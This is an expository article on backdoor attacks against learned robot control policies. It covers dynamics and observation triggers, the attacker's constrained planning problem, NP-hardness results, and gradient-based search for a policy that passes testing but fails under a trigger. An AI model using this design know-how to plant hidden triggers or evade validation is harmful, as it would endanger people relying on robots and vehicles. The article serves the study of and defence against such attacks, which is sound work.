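# Backdoor attacks on learned control policies in Markov decision processes

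## What a backdoored control policy is

A control policy is a rule for choosing a machine's next action based on its current situation. Robots and vehicles run on such policies, and engineers increasingly train them instead of writing them by hand. In a backdoor attack, an adversary supplies a policy that performs well in testing. Once the policy is running on a real system, the adversary slightly disturbs that system. This disturbance, called the trigger, causes the policy to start serving the adversary's purpose.

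Backdoor attacks began in image classification, where a small patch added to an image makes a classifier return a label the attacker chose. In control, a wrong action also changes the system's state, so the damage can arrive many steps after the trigger. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the triggered action can even look rewarding at the time, as long as it leads to a bad state.

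### Control as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step control. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook describes an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when its charge is low, return to its base to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

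If a search starts when the battery is low, the battery stays low with probability β and runs out with probability 1 − β. The MDP's dynamics consist of such transition probabilities for every state and action. The nominal dynamics are those of the undisturbed system.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is a coin toss between searching and waiting. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

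V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If a failure stops all reward after the first step, the total is 1.

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least (1 − ε) times the best achievable value. If the best value is 100 and ε is 0.02, any policy worth 98 or more qualifies. Because the definition constrains only the total value, two ε-optimal policies can choose different actions in many states, and an attacker can exploit this freedom.

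### Why people run policies they did not train

Bharti and colleagues expected many users to adopt pretrained policies from parties they cannot vouch for, because training a good policy for a hard task takes resources that most users lack.

Robotics has since moved that way. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library through which the robot-learning community has shared hundreds of models, and which lets a user run one in fewer than 40 lines of code. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the library, counts more than 2 million public models of all kinds on its platform, and reports that the number of robotics datasets there grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025. When NVIDIA brought its robot model Isaac GR00T 1.7 to LeRobot in July 2026, it said the partnership links 3 million robotics developers with 16 million AI builders.

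These figures measure exposure, not the number of attacks. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads, which suggests that an attacker cannot simply upload a bad policy and wait for people to download it. Most shared robot policies learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by maximising a reward. The definitions here still cover them, because a policy is any rule that maps situations to actions, however it was produced.

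An attacker can also plant a backdoor without supplying the finished policy. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who publishes a doctored simulator, which victims use to train their own policies and so train the backdoor into them. *When the World Lies* (2026) considers an attacker who compromises only a pretrained world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The victim then trains a new controller on top of it with clean data.

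In the basic case, the attacker supplies the policy and can later act on the system. *Strategic Planning of Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows the whole MDP in advance and has its own reward function. The attacker's reward need not be the victim's loss. For example, a thief may want a delivery robot to pass a particular door and not care whether the parcel arrives.

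The victim can do much less than the attacker. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) assumes a defender who can only download or outsource the final policy. Bharti and colleagues allow the user some trials in a trigger-free environment, and their example is a driver who tests a downloaded driving policy for a few days in an enclosed facility. In both cases the victim lacks the resources to train a replacement and can learn about the policy only by running it when the trigger is absent.

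### Dynamics triggers and observation triggers

An attacker can activate the backdoor in the can-collecting robot's policy in two ways. A dynamics trigger changes the transition probabilities but leaves the policy's observations accurate. For example, the attacker could swap in a worn battery, which lowers β, the probability that the robot can search on a low charge without flattening the battery. The charge gauge would still read correctly. An observation trigger changes the policy's observations. For example, the attacker could leave a sound battery in place but make the gauge read "high" when the charge is low, so that the policy returns an action suited to a high charge.

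Wei and colleagues study dynamics triggers, which they say can be produced by tampering with the signals to the system's actuators (its motors, for instance) or by changing the external environment. Bharti and colleagues study observation triggers. In their model, the attacker adds the trigger to the state that the policy perceives, and the policy picks an action for that false state, but the environment's next state depends on the action and the true state.

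Observation triggers can be sensor readings as well as images. *Angel or Demon* (2026) includes one for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The attacker forces the left leg's contact sensor to output zero, so the controller misjudges whether that leg has touched the ground. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses printable patterns as triggers against a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and stresses that a real attacker can usually alter only some of a robot's inputs.

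A physical trigger, such as a sticker on a wall, blurs the line between a falsified observation and a real change in the environment, because a working camera records it accurately. *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. A simulated four-legged robot walks over a patch of small stones, its foot sensors measure the contact forces accurately, and a compromised planner then starts steering it toward a cylinder representing a person. In offline tests, the planner switched targets in 76.25% of the cases with the patch and behaved normally in 98.75% of the clean cases.

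The patch belongs with the observation triggers, although it resembles a dynamics trigger because it alters the footing. Rough ground does not by itself push a robot toward a person, and the harm comes from the planner's learned response to a pattern in its inputs. The same reasoning applies to a type of attack that *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists separately from patches, in which an opponent in a two-player game makes real moves in a particular sequence that serves as the signal to set off the backdoor.

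### Backdoors and ordinary disturbances

A worn battery or a false gauge would also harm a policy without a backdoor. In an ordinary adversarial disturbance, the attacker looks for a weakness in the existing policy, whereas a backdoor attacker arranges the weakness beforehand by choosing or shaping the policy with the trigger in mind. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. A jailbreak manipulates the input at run time, while a backdoor relies on an association planted earlier, which an otherwise harmless input can set off.

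Some damage under a trigger is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. The policy should be compared with an honest policy facing an attacker of the same strength. Wei and colleagues report results that can be used for this comparison, from a simulated robot on a six-by-six grid whose moves sometimes slip sideways. When they required the supplied policy to be exactly optimal, the trigger still lowered its value to 7.67. When they let the policy give up as much as 20% of the best value, they found one that scored 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. So a good part of the damage in this grid did not require a backdoor. The attacker achieved the further drop from 7.67 to 1.27 by influencing the policy.

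### A backdoor made of a preference

The grid mixes the two effects, and a smaller example separates them. A robot has two routes to its goal. The safe route always pays 10. The risky route pays 12 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot falls into a trap and the trip pays −10. On average the risky route is worth

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−10) = 9.8

A supplied policy that always takes the risky route is within 2% of the best. Now the attacker pulls a dynamics trigger that raises the probability of the trap to 0.3:

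0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−10) = 5.4

The policy's value is 45% lower than it was in testing. The same trigger would not have reduced the value of a clean policy on the safe route, so the whole loss here is due to the backdoor.

The attacker can also settle for less damage by choosing a policy that takes the risky route on only half its trips. This policy loses 1% of its value in testing and still loses more than a fifth under the trigger.

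| Share of trips on the risky route | Value with trap probability 0.1 | Value with trap probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |

The risky route scores 0.2 points lower than the safe route in testing and 4.6 points lower once the trigger is on, a loss 23 times as large. The size of the triggered loss depends on the perturbation bound d, the most the trigger may change any single transition probability. Under the worst permitted trigger, the risky route's expected score is 9.8 − 22d, which gives the 5.4 above when d = 0.2 and 8.7 when d = 0.05.

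This policy prefers a fragile route that is almost as good as the best one. It contains no hidden code and responds to no secret input, and an engineer could have arrived at it in good faith. If the trap probability were 0.09 to begin with, the risky route would be worth 10.02, and an honest planner would choose it. Nothing in this policy alone marks it as malicious, which is why both Wei and colleagues and Bharti and colleagues define the attack as a policy together with a trigger.

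### Behaviour that testing never reaches

Bharti and colleagues consider a different attack, in which an autonomous car drives normally under a downloaded policy until the attacker puts a special sticker within view of its camera, and then the policy crashes the car. Formally, their backdoor policy is identical to an optimal policy on every state that the optimal policy visits in the clean environment. It can do almost anything on other states, as long as its action probabilities don't change too abruptly between neighbouring states.

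In their toy example, a single false observation triggers the backdoor. In normal operation, every state lies on a single line. Going left from the start gives no immediate reward but a reward of 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), or 99 with γ = 0.99. Going right gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. The backdoor policy normally goes left, but the attacker shifts the perceived starting point off the line, to a spot where the policy goes right. The robot receives its reward of 1 and can never get back. This reduces the value from 99 to 1, even though the reward on the first step rises from 0 to 1.

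Rathbun and colleagues also require that the triggered states not overlap with the normal ones, and they aim for one fixed action in every triggered state. In their demonstration on a real robot, that action is "accelerate", and the trigger makes the robot drive into another one at an intersection it otherwise crosses safely.

A policy can be pictured as a table that lists an action for every state. Someone who tests the two-route policy sees the row that matters, because the entry is "take the risky route" and the robot takes it. The tester doesn't see how that choice performs when traps are three times as common. In the sticker policy, the harmful entries are in rows for states that never occur in normal driving, so every entry the tester sees is correct. Even a tester who knew the optimal policy and compared actions one by one would find no difference in those entries. The same comparison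 would reveal the two-route policy's odd choice of route, though it would be hard to call that choice sabotage.

Fragile preferences tend to go with dynamics triggers and hidden behaviour with observation triggers, but there are exceptions. A driving policy that keeps very close to the kerb is fragile to a small error in its position reading, which is an observation trigger. A dynamics trigger can also activate hidden behaviour, or something close to it. Wei and colleagues require only that the policy's value be near the best, and rarely visited states contribute little to that value. Their trigger cannot create transitions that were impossible in the original system, so testing could in principle reach every state the attacker uses, but it may not do so often. If the undisturbed system enters some state in one run out of a thousand, a policy that loses its entire reward there can still score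 99.9% of the best in testing, and the attacker can then use the trigger to make that state common.

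## The attack as a planning problem in an enlarged decision process

An attacker who wants to turn a rare state into a common one has to design the policy and the trigger together, because the best choice of each depends on the other. In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Wei and colleagues treat this as a single planning problem. They build a larger decision process whose plans cover both the policy's actions and the attacker's disturbances, and look for the best plan. In a later, retitled revision, they do the same with a smaller process and an attacker who knows less.

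### The pair and its conditions

A backdoor strategy is a pair (π, κ) of a policy and a trigger. At every time step t, the trigger sets the transition probabilities P⁽ᵗ⁾ for the next move. The ordinary reward for action a in state s is r(s, a), and the attacker's reward is b(s, a). Once the trigger is on, the attacker wants to maximize the expected discounted sum of b. An attacker who wants the system to fail would set b = −r. The thief who cares only about one door would set b to 1 when the robot passes it and 0 otherwise.

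To count as stealthy, the trigger must respect the perturbation bound d at every time step, for every state and action:

|P⁽ᵗ⁾(s′|s, a) − P₀(s′|s, a)| ≤ d

Here P₀ is the nominal dynamics and s′ is the next state. The policy must also be ε-optimal under P₀. Wei and colleagues bound the trigger to hide the attack at run time, when the victim has only limited data, and require ε-optimality so that the policy passes validation. Their definition also requires the pair to maximize the attacker's reward, so it excludes attacks that would stay hidden but achieve less than the maximum.

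In their experiments, d limits the change in each probability separately, which still allows a large total change when an action has many possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states, each with probability 1%. With d = 0.05, the trigger may raise 16 of these probabilities to 6%, which leaves 4% for the other 84 states together.

The ε condition depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to the value of every policy without changing how the policies rank. But if the best value was 100 before, it is now 200, and an ε of 0.02 allows a loss of 4 instead of 2. If the rewards are mostly penalties and even the best value is negative, no policy can meet the condition as written.

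### A trigger with a finite memory

A trigger's choice could in principle depend on everything that has happened so far, but that record grows without limit, so Wei and colleagues give the trigger a finite memory.

The memory is always in one of a finite set Q of memory states, and it begins in a fixed one, q₀. After each step the attacker updates it by a fixed rule δ. If the system was in state s, the policy took action a and the system moved to s′, the new memory state is

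q′ = δ(q, (s, a, s′))

The attacker also prepares K alternative dynamics, P₁ to P_K. Each is a full set of transition probabilities with the same states, actions and allowed transitions as the nominal dynamics. At each step, the trigger draws an index k from a distribution κ(k|q) that depends on its current memory state q, and P_k then governs the next transition.

For example, suppose that when the can-collecting robot searches on low charge, the battery stays low with probability 0.8 and otherwise runs flat. The attacker can use either the nominal dynamics or a worn battery that reduces the 0.8 to 0.7. The memory holds the last two charge readings. It starts blank, becomes "low" when the charge drops, and becomes "low, low" if the robot then gets through a search without running flat. In the memory state "low, low", the trigger chooses between the two batteries with equal probability, and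 in every other memory state it keeps the nominal dynamics. A second search on low charge therefore leaves the battery low with probability 0.75.

This memory doesn't record whether the robot searched on low charge or waited. The attacker could record this, since the update rule receives the action as well as the two states. In their first test case, Wei and colleagues store only the last three states the system has visited.

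The attacker fixes the menu, the memory states and the update rule in advance, and planning determines only the output probabilities. The trigger also draws its menu item independently of the policy's action at that step, so it cannot select the most harmful disturbance for that action.

### Why a mixture stays within the bound

The attacker can produce any success probability between 0.7 and 0.8 by using a biased coin to choose between the two batteries. None of these is further from the nominal 0.8 than the worn battery's 0.7. For any menu, randomizing takes the attacker no further from the nominal behavior than the furthest single option does.

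Let the trigger use weights w₁ to w_K, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The probability of moving to s′ is then

P_w(s′|s, a) = w₁P₁(s′|s, a) + … + w_K P_K(s′|s, a)

Because the weights add up to 1, P₀ equals w₁P₀ + … + w_K P₀. Subtracting this from the line above gives

P_w − P₀ = w₁(P₁ − P₀) + … + w_K(P_K − P₀)

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms. If every menu item is within d of P₀, the terms have sizes of at most w₁d, w₂d and so on, and these bounds add up to d.

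Wei and colleagues prove this for a menu whose items all lie within d of each other, so that any mixture lies within d of every item. The stealth condition concerns distance from the nominal dynamics P₀, so it requires the version above. The two versions differ because two items that are each within d of P₀ can be as much as 2d apart.

Mixtures of the menu all respect the bound, but they leave out most of the dynamics that do. The first test case has five states and three actions, so a full set of dynamics has up to 60 free numbers (four for each of the 15 state-action pairs), but the attacker's menu has only three items. The best plan is best only for that menu, and an attacker with a better menu might do more damage with the same d.

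### Two copies of the system side by side

The first version of the enlarged process runs two copies of the system at once. The clean copy follows the nominal dynamics and the disturbed copy follows whatever the trigger selects. Both start in the same state. A state of the whole process is (s₀, s₁, q), which consists of the clean copy's state, the disturbed copy's state and the trigger's memory. An action is (a₀, a₁, k), one ordinary action for each copy and one item from the menu. The probability of moving to (s₀′, s₁′, q′) is

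P₀(s₀′|s₀, a₀) × P_k(s₁′|s₁, a₁)

if q′ is the memory state that the update rule gives, and zero otherwise. The clean copy pays the ordinary reward r(s₀, a₀), whose expected discounted sum is V₀. The disturbed copy pays the attacker's reward b(s₁, a₁), whose expected discounted sum is V₁.

Wei and colleagues admit only plans in which the probability of a joint action has this form:

π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × κ(k|q)

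The same π appears twice because the attacker supplies a single policy, and a policy that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish testing from attack. They describe this as a cooperative game in which the policy and the trigger are players with different observations and a shared payoff.

Even a tiny system produces a fairly large game. The test case has five possible states, and the memory holds at most the last three visited. Counting the blank memory, this makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 memory states. Combining these with five clean and five disturbed states gives 5 × 5 × 156 = 3,900 game states. At most a fifth of them can occur, because after the first step the newest entry in the memory is always the disturbed copy's current state.

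There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint actions, so a plan that allowed any joint action in any state would need a table of 105,300 probabilities. An admissible plan needs only 15 probabilities for the policy and 468 for the trigger.

### The optimisation problem and the theorem

The attacker's problem is now

maximise V₁(π, κ)
subject to V₀(π) ≥ (1 − ε)V₀∗

where V₀∗ is the best achievable value in the undisturbed system. As long as V₀∗ is not negative, an honest optimal policy satisfies the constraint, so the attacker always has at least one policy to choose from. The trigger appears only in the objective, since it is off during testing.

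Wei and colleagues prove that a solution to this problem is a stealthy backdoor strategy. Their proof compares the enlarged process with the attack it represents, one copy at a time. The clean copy's moves depend only on s₀ and a₀, so V₀ is the policy's ordinary value in testing. In the disturbed copy, the process draws one menu item at random, whereas the strategy applies a weighted mixture of the items. Both give the same probabilities for the next state, just as a fair coin toss between batteries with success rates of 0.8 and 0.7 gives a success rate of 0.75. Since this holds at every step, whole runs also have the same probabilities, and V₁ is the value the attacker would actually get.

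The best admissible plan is therefore the best attack that uses this menu, this memory and a policy based on the current state. The theorem doesn't establish that a damaging attack exists. If all near-optimal policies in a system are robust, the solution may be hardly better for the attacker than an honest policy. Determining whether a particular system allows a damaging attack requires solving the problem for that system.

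### One copy and a less informed attacker

The two copies never affect each other after the start. The clean copy only puts V₀ and V₁ into the same process, and an attacker can just as well measure V₀ by running the policy in the original system. In the revision, Wei and colleagues drop the clean copy. A state is then (s, q), an action is (a, k), and the constraint on V₀ is unchanged.

The saving grows with the size of the system. The table compares the test case with a system of 36 states, the number of cells in a six-by-six grid. Both have a memory of the last three states.

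| | 5 states | 36 states |
|---|---|---|
| Memory states | 156 | 47,989 |
| Two copies and the memory | 3,900 | 62,193,744 |
| One copy and the memory | 780 | 1,727,604 |

Combining a system's states with the memory states of its controller is a standard technique. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) uses it for ordinary controllers with finite memory. (A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP whose controller sees only an imperfect signal of the state.) In the enlarged system, a controller with memory becomes a rule that depends only on the current observation and memory state.

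The revision also assumes that the attacker knows less. In the first version, the attacker knows every transition probability, and the trigger's memory records the true states. In the revision, the attacker observes the state only partially, for example through a camera in one corridor of a building, and the memory records those observations. The attacker also no longer needs the transition probabilities, because a black-box simulator is enough. Such a simulator returns the next state and reward for a chosen action without exposing its internal model. The attacker can run a candidate policy many times with and without the trigger and average the results. To set the threshold for V₀, the attacker also needs an estimate of V₀∗, which they can get by training an honest policy in the ordinary way.

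Wei and colleagues state the equivalence theorem for this version without writing out a proof. The argument about coin tosses and mixtures still works, because it doesn't depend on what the memory records.

### When the trigger's memory is worth having

Partial observation gives the trigger's memory a purpose that it lacks in the first version. In that version, once the policy π is fixed, the disturbed system is an MDP whose actions are the menu items the trigger chooses from. An ordinary discounted MDP always has an optimal deterministic rule that depends only on the current state. The constraint doesn't affect this because it applies only to π.

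So if the trigger can depend on the current state, letting it also depend on earlier states or mix menu items does not make the attack more harmful, whatever the policy is. The trigger for the can-collecting robot could do at least as well using only the present charge, without the previous reading. In the five-state test case, a memory of one state would have been enough, and the two-copy game would have had 150 states instead of 3,900. Wei and colleagues correctly present history-dependent triggers as more sophisticated than memoryless ones, but in a fully observed system this sophistication does not increase the harm.

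Memory is useful to an attacker who cannot see the state, because past observations help to infer it. Memory would also matter if the attacker's total disturbance over a run were limited, or if the policy itself had memory.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming is the usual way to solve an MDP whose probabilities are known. It calculates the best achievable future value from each state and picks the action that achieves it. It relies on being able to choose the action in each state independently of the actions chosen in other states.

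In the enlarged process, that freedom produces plans that no attacker could carry out. The robot's safe route is worth 10, and its risky route is worth 9.8 in testing and 5.4 under the trigger. If the attacker wants the robot to fail, dynamic programming would send the clean copy down the safe route and the disturbed copy down the risky one. This plan would lose nothing in testing and do the full damage under the trigger. But the robot stands at the same fork in both cases, so a real policy must take the risky route with the same probability p in both. It then scores 10 − 0.2p in testing, and an ε of 0.01 allows p to be at most 0.5.

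Dynamic programming would also let the policy's action depend on the trigger's memory, which the policy cannot observe. An optimal attack doesn't need that dependence in the fully observed version, but the attacker may lose a lot without it in the revision, because the memory determines which disturbance is likely to come next.

A limit on lost value would be easy to handle on its own. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, write an ordinary MDP as a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the system spends in state s while taking action a. They must satisfy a balance equation for every state s′:

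Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ P₀(s′|s, a) x(s, a)

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. Expected reward is also a linear function of x, so requiring a minimum value in testing would add one more linear condition.

The problem loses this form when both copies must share a policy. The clean and the disturbed copy spend different shares of time in a state s, but π(a|s) must be the same in both. Each x is then a product of two unknowns, the time spent in the state and the probability of the action. Vlassis and colleagues show that the same kind of product appears for a "blind" controller, which has to use the same action probabilities in every state. They prove that finding the best such controller is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case would also solve many well-known problems for which no one knows an efficient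 method. Their proof uses one of these problems, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected.

### The same fork, reached by different paths

If the attacker penalises the value lost in testing with a weight λ, the problem becomes maximising V₁ + λV₀, a weighted sum of one policy's values under two sets of dynamics. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study a similar sum for an honest planner, who wants good results under both the nominal and the worst possible dynamics. They give a small example in which the best action depends on the past.

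The system first goes left or right with equal probability. If it goes right, it always reaches a fork. If it goes left, it receives a reward of 10 under the nominal dynamics and reaches the fork only under the worst-case dynamics. The choice at the fork is between a safe action that always gives a reward of 5 and a risky one that gives 8 under the nominal dynamics and 4 under the worst-case dynamics.

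A system that came from the right could be under either set of dynamics. Over the two sets, the gamble adds 8 + 4 = 12 to the planner's total and the safe action adds 5 + 5 = 10, so the gamble is better. A system that came from the left can be at the fork only under the worst-case dynamics, where the safe action is better because it adds 5 and the gamble adds 4. A policy that sees only the fork cannot choose the better action in both cases, because that choice depends on where the system came from.

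For a backdoor attacker, arriving from the left would be evidence that the trigger is on. A policy with memory could behave well until it saw such evidence and only then turn harmful. Wei and colleagues define policies generally enough to use the whole history, but they search only among policies that use the current state alone. Their solutions may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by supplying a policy with memory, such as a recurrent neural network.

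### How hard the shared-policy problem is

The problem of finding one policy that suits several MDPs also arises outside security. In medicine, for example, published studies can disagree about a patient's risk. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton) considers how to plan blood pressure and cholesterol treatment under several risk models at once, and shows that finding the policy with the best weighted average value across the models is at least NP-hard. That average has the same form as V₁ + λV₀. *Infinite-Horizon MMDPs* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) reports that the hardness also holds when the process has no fixed end, as in the backdoor problem.

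Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, explain why working backwards fails here. A state's value depends on which model is true, so giving it a single value requires weighting the models. The right weights depend on how likely the policy is to reach the state under each model, because reaching a state is evidence about which model is true. The weights therefore depend on earlier decisions, which a backward calculation hasn't made yet. Su and Petrik alternate between calculating the weights and improving the policy. Each round leaves the policy at least as good as before, but the method may end at a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists.

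Approximation can also be hard. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) includes a proof that, with many MDPs and as few as three steps, guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best average reward is NP-hard.

The number of MDPs in that proof grows with the size of the problem, whereas an attack with a fixed trigger involves only two sets of dynamics. Li (2025) proves in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding a single policy whose expected cost stays low under two sets of dynamics is already NP-hard. Checking a proposed policy is easy because it only requires solving two systems of linear equations.

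Li's first proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The policy faces one number at a time and chooses between two actions. One action incurs that number as a cost under the first set of dynamics, and the other incurs it under the second. The larger of the two total costs is smallest exactly when the policy splits the list evenly. For the list 3, 5, 8, it would take one action for the 8 and the other for the 3 and the 5.

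A policy that tosses a fair coin for every number would get around this, because both expected totals would be half the sum. Li's second proof adds a follow-up choice after each number, with a cost that the policy avoids only by choosing one side with probability 1. This shows that the problem is also NP-hard for randomised policies.

Li also constructs a small example with a misleading local optimum. The policy's cost is 0 if it always takes the first of two opening actions and −1 if it always takes the second. As the probability of the second action rises from zero, the cost first climbs to 1/3, even if the later decisions are chosen optimally. A method that takes only small improving steps would stay at the first action.

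The two sets of dynamics in Li's hardness proofs are complete opposites at the states where the policy has a choice, so d would have to be 1. The proofs don't show whether the problem is still hard when d is small. But small changes can accumulate. Suppose a robot in a corridor, 50 steps from either end, moves forward with probability 0.525 and backward with probability 0.475. It leaves by the forward end 99.3% of the time. If a trigger swaps the two probabilities, a change of only 0.05, the robot leaves by the back end 99.3% of the time. Such a corridor could replace one of Li's reversed actions if the discount factor is close enough to 1 for rewards about 1,000 steps away to matter. This suggests, but does not prove, that a small d does not make the problem easy.

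Bovy and colleagues study policies that use only the current state and the time, and that must do well in the worst of several environments. They prove that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The best policy generally has to randomise, and without memory it cannot coordinate its random choices at different steps. Memory can remove this obstacle, and for blind controllers the problem drops to the level of NP once the controller has at least as many memory states as there are environments.

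In the revised attack, the trigger must choose disturbances without seeing the full state, which makes planning harder even when the policy is fixed. According to *My Brain is Full* (2013), limiting a controller's memory makes planning under partial observation easier in the worst case, but the problem remains NP-hard. Vlassis and colleagues show that it is also NP-hard for controllers that randomise and use only their latest observation.

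These results concern the worst case, and small systems can still be manageable. In the fully observed test case, ordinary dynamic programming finds the best trigger for any given policy, so the hard part is searching over policies, which have ten free parameters (two action probabilities for each of five states). A thorough global search might be feasible at that size and would show how close a faster method comes to the optimum. Wei and colleagues instead use gradient steps, which scale to larger systems but can stop at a local optimum.

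## Finding the policy and trigger by gradient steps, and what two small experiments showed

A gradient method starts with some policy and trigger, estimates which small change would help the attacker most, makes that change and repeats. Wei and colleagues use one that adjusts a single table of action probabilities. The same policy therefore runs both in testing and under the trigger, so the mismatch that makes dynamic programming fail cannot arise.

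### Gradients from sampled runs

Probabilities are awkward to adjust in small steps because they must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Wei and colleagues therefore give each action in each state a score θ(s, a), which can be any number, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′. Raising an action's score makes that action more likely and the others less likely. The trigger also has scores, one for each menu item in each memory state.

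The gradient of a value V is the list of rates at which V changes as each score changes, and the attacker can estimate it from simulated runs. Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ and R(τ) its discounted total reward, so that V is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all possible runs. The slope of p(τ) equals p(τ) times the slope of its logarithm, which gives

∇V = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out because they do not depend on the scores. This leaves

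∇V = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The attacker averages the expression in brackets over a batch of runs, an estimator called REINFORCE. It doesn't contain the transition probabilities, so a black-box simulator is enough. For the trigger's scores, the attacker replaces π(aₜ|sₜ) with κ(kₜ|qₜ).

The method credits every action in a run with the run's total reward, including rewards that came before the action. This makes the gradient estimate from a single run noisy, so the attacker needs large batches of runs.

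### The switching rule

The attacker wants to raise V₁, the attacker's reward with the trigger on, while keeping V₀, the policy's value in testing, above the floor of (1 − ε)V₀∗. In each round, the attacker simulates one batch of runs without the trigger and one with it. If the estimated V₀ is below the floor, the attacker takes a repair step, which changes only the policy in the direction that raises V₀. Otherwise, the attacker takes an attack step, which changes the policy and the trigger together in the direction that raises V₁. The search ends when the changes become very small or after a set number of rounds.

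In the example of the robot with a safe and a risky route, ε = 0.01 gives a floor of 9.9, which limits p, the probability of the risky route, to 0.5. Under the trigger, the robot scores 10 − 4.6p. Suppose the attacker wants the robot to fail, adjusts only the risky route's score, and makes each step 0.1 (the learning rate) times the gradient.

At p = 0.5 the policy just meets the floor, so the attacker takes an attack step. The score rises by 0.1 × 4.6 × p(1 − p) = 0.115, which takes p to about 0.529 and the value in testing to 9.894. This is below the floor, so the attacker switches to repair, but each repair step lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.2 × p(1 − p), or about 0.005. Undoing one attack step therefore takes about 23 repair steps, so the search stays near the floor and nearly all its rounds are repair steps.

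With a stopping threshold of 0.01, the search would stop at the first repair step because that step is so short. It would then return the policy with p = 0.529, which narrowly fails to meet the floor. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the last policy that met the floor.

Noise in the estimate of V₀ is a bigger problem. At p = 0.5 the result of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 4.7, so an average over 100 trips is typically off by 0.47. The slack is only 0.1, so the choice between repair and attack would be nearly random. An attacker who knows the transition probabilities can avoid this by calculating V₀ exactly.

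Softmax scores also slow the search near deterministic policies. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so steps there are about 250 times shorter. An attacker who starts from a well-trained honest policy therefore makes slow progress at first, because that policy almost always takes the best action.

### One set of dynamics

The switching rule is much older than backdoor attacks. Jia and Grimmer (2022), in *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization*, call it classic and analyse it for convex problems, where every local optimum is global. Policy values are not convex in the action probabilities, so control problems need a separate argument.

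Xu, Lang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, use a switching rule for safe reinforcement learning, where a policy must earn reward while keeping some cost, such as collisions, under a limit. The usual method adds the cost to the objective with an adjustable weight. Xu and colleagues point out that this weight can take many rounds to fall after the policy has come back within the limit, and meanwhile the search keeps reducing a cost that is already low enough. The switching rule goes back to increasing reward at once and has no weight to tune.

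The 2021 paper *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* compares three methods on a randomly generated problem. The switching rule satisfied the constraint quickly but approached the best achievable reward slowly. Its remaining error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so 100 times as many iterations cut it to about a tenth. With the same increase, the paper's own method cut its error to between a hundredth and a sixtieth.

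Xu and colleagues prove that the switching rule reaches the global optimum when it uses softmax scores and natural gradients (gradients rescaled to account for how much each score affects the policy's behaviour). They also choose the final policy from those that met the limit within a tolerance, whereas Wei and colleagues return the latest one.

The theorem covers only the case where the reward and the cost arise from the same dynamics. Its proof measures the distance between the current policy and the best one, weighting each state by how often the best policy visits it, so reward steps and cost steps can share one measure of progress. In a backdoor attack, the best policy visits states at different frequencies in testing and under the trigger, which gives two measures of distance. The theorem does not apply because a step can reduce one distance while increasing the other.

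### Two sets of dynamics

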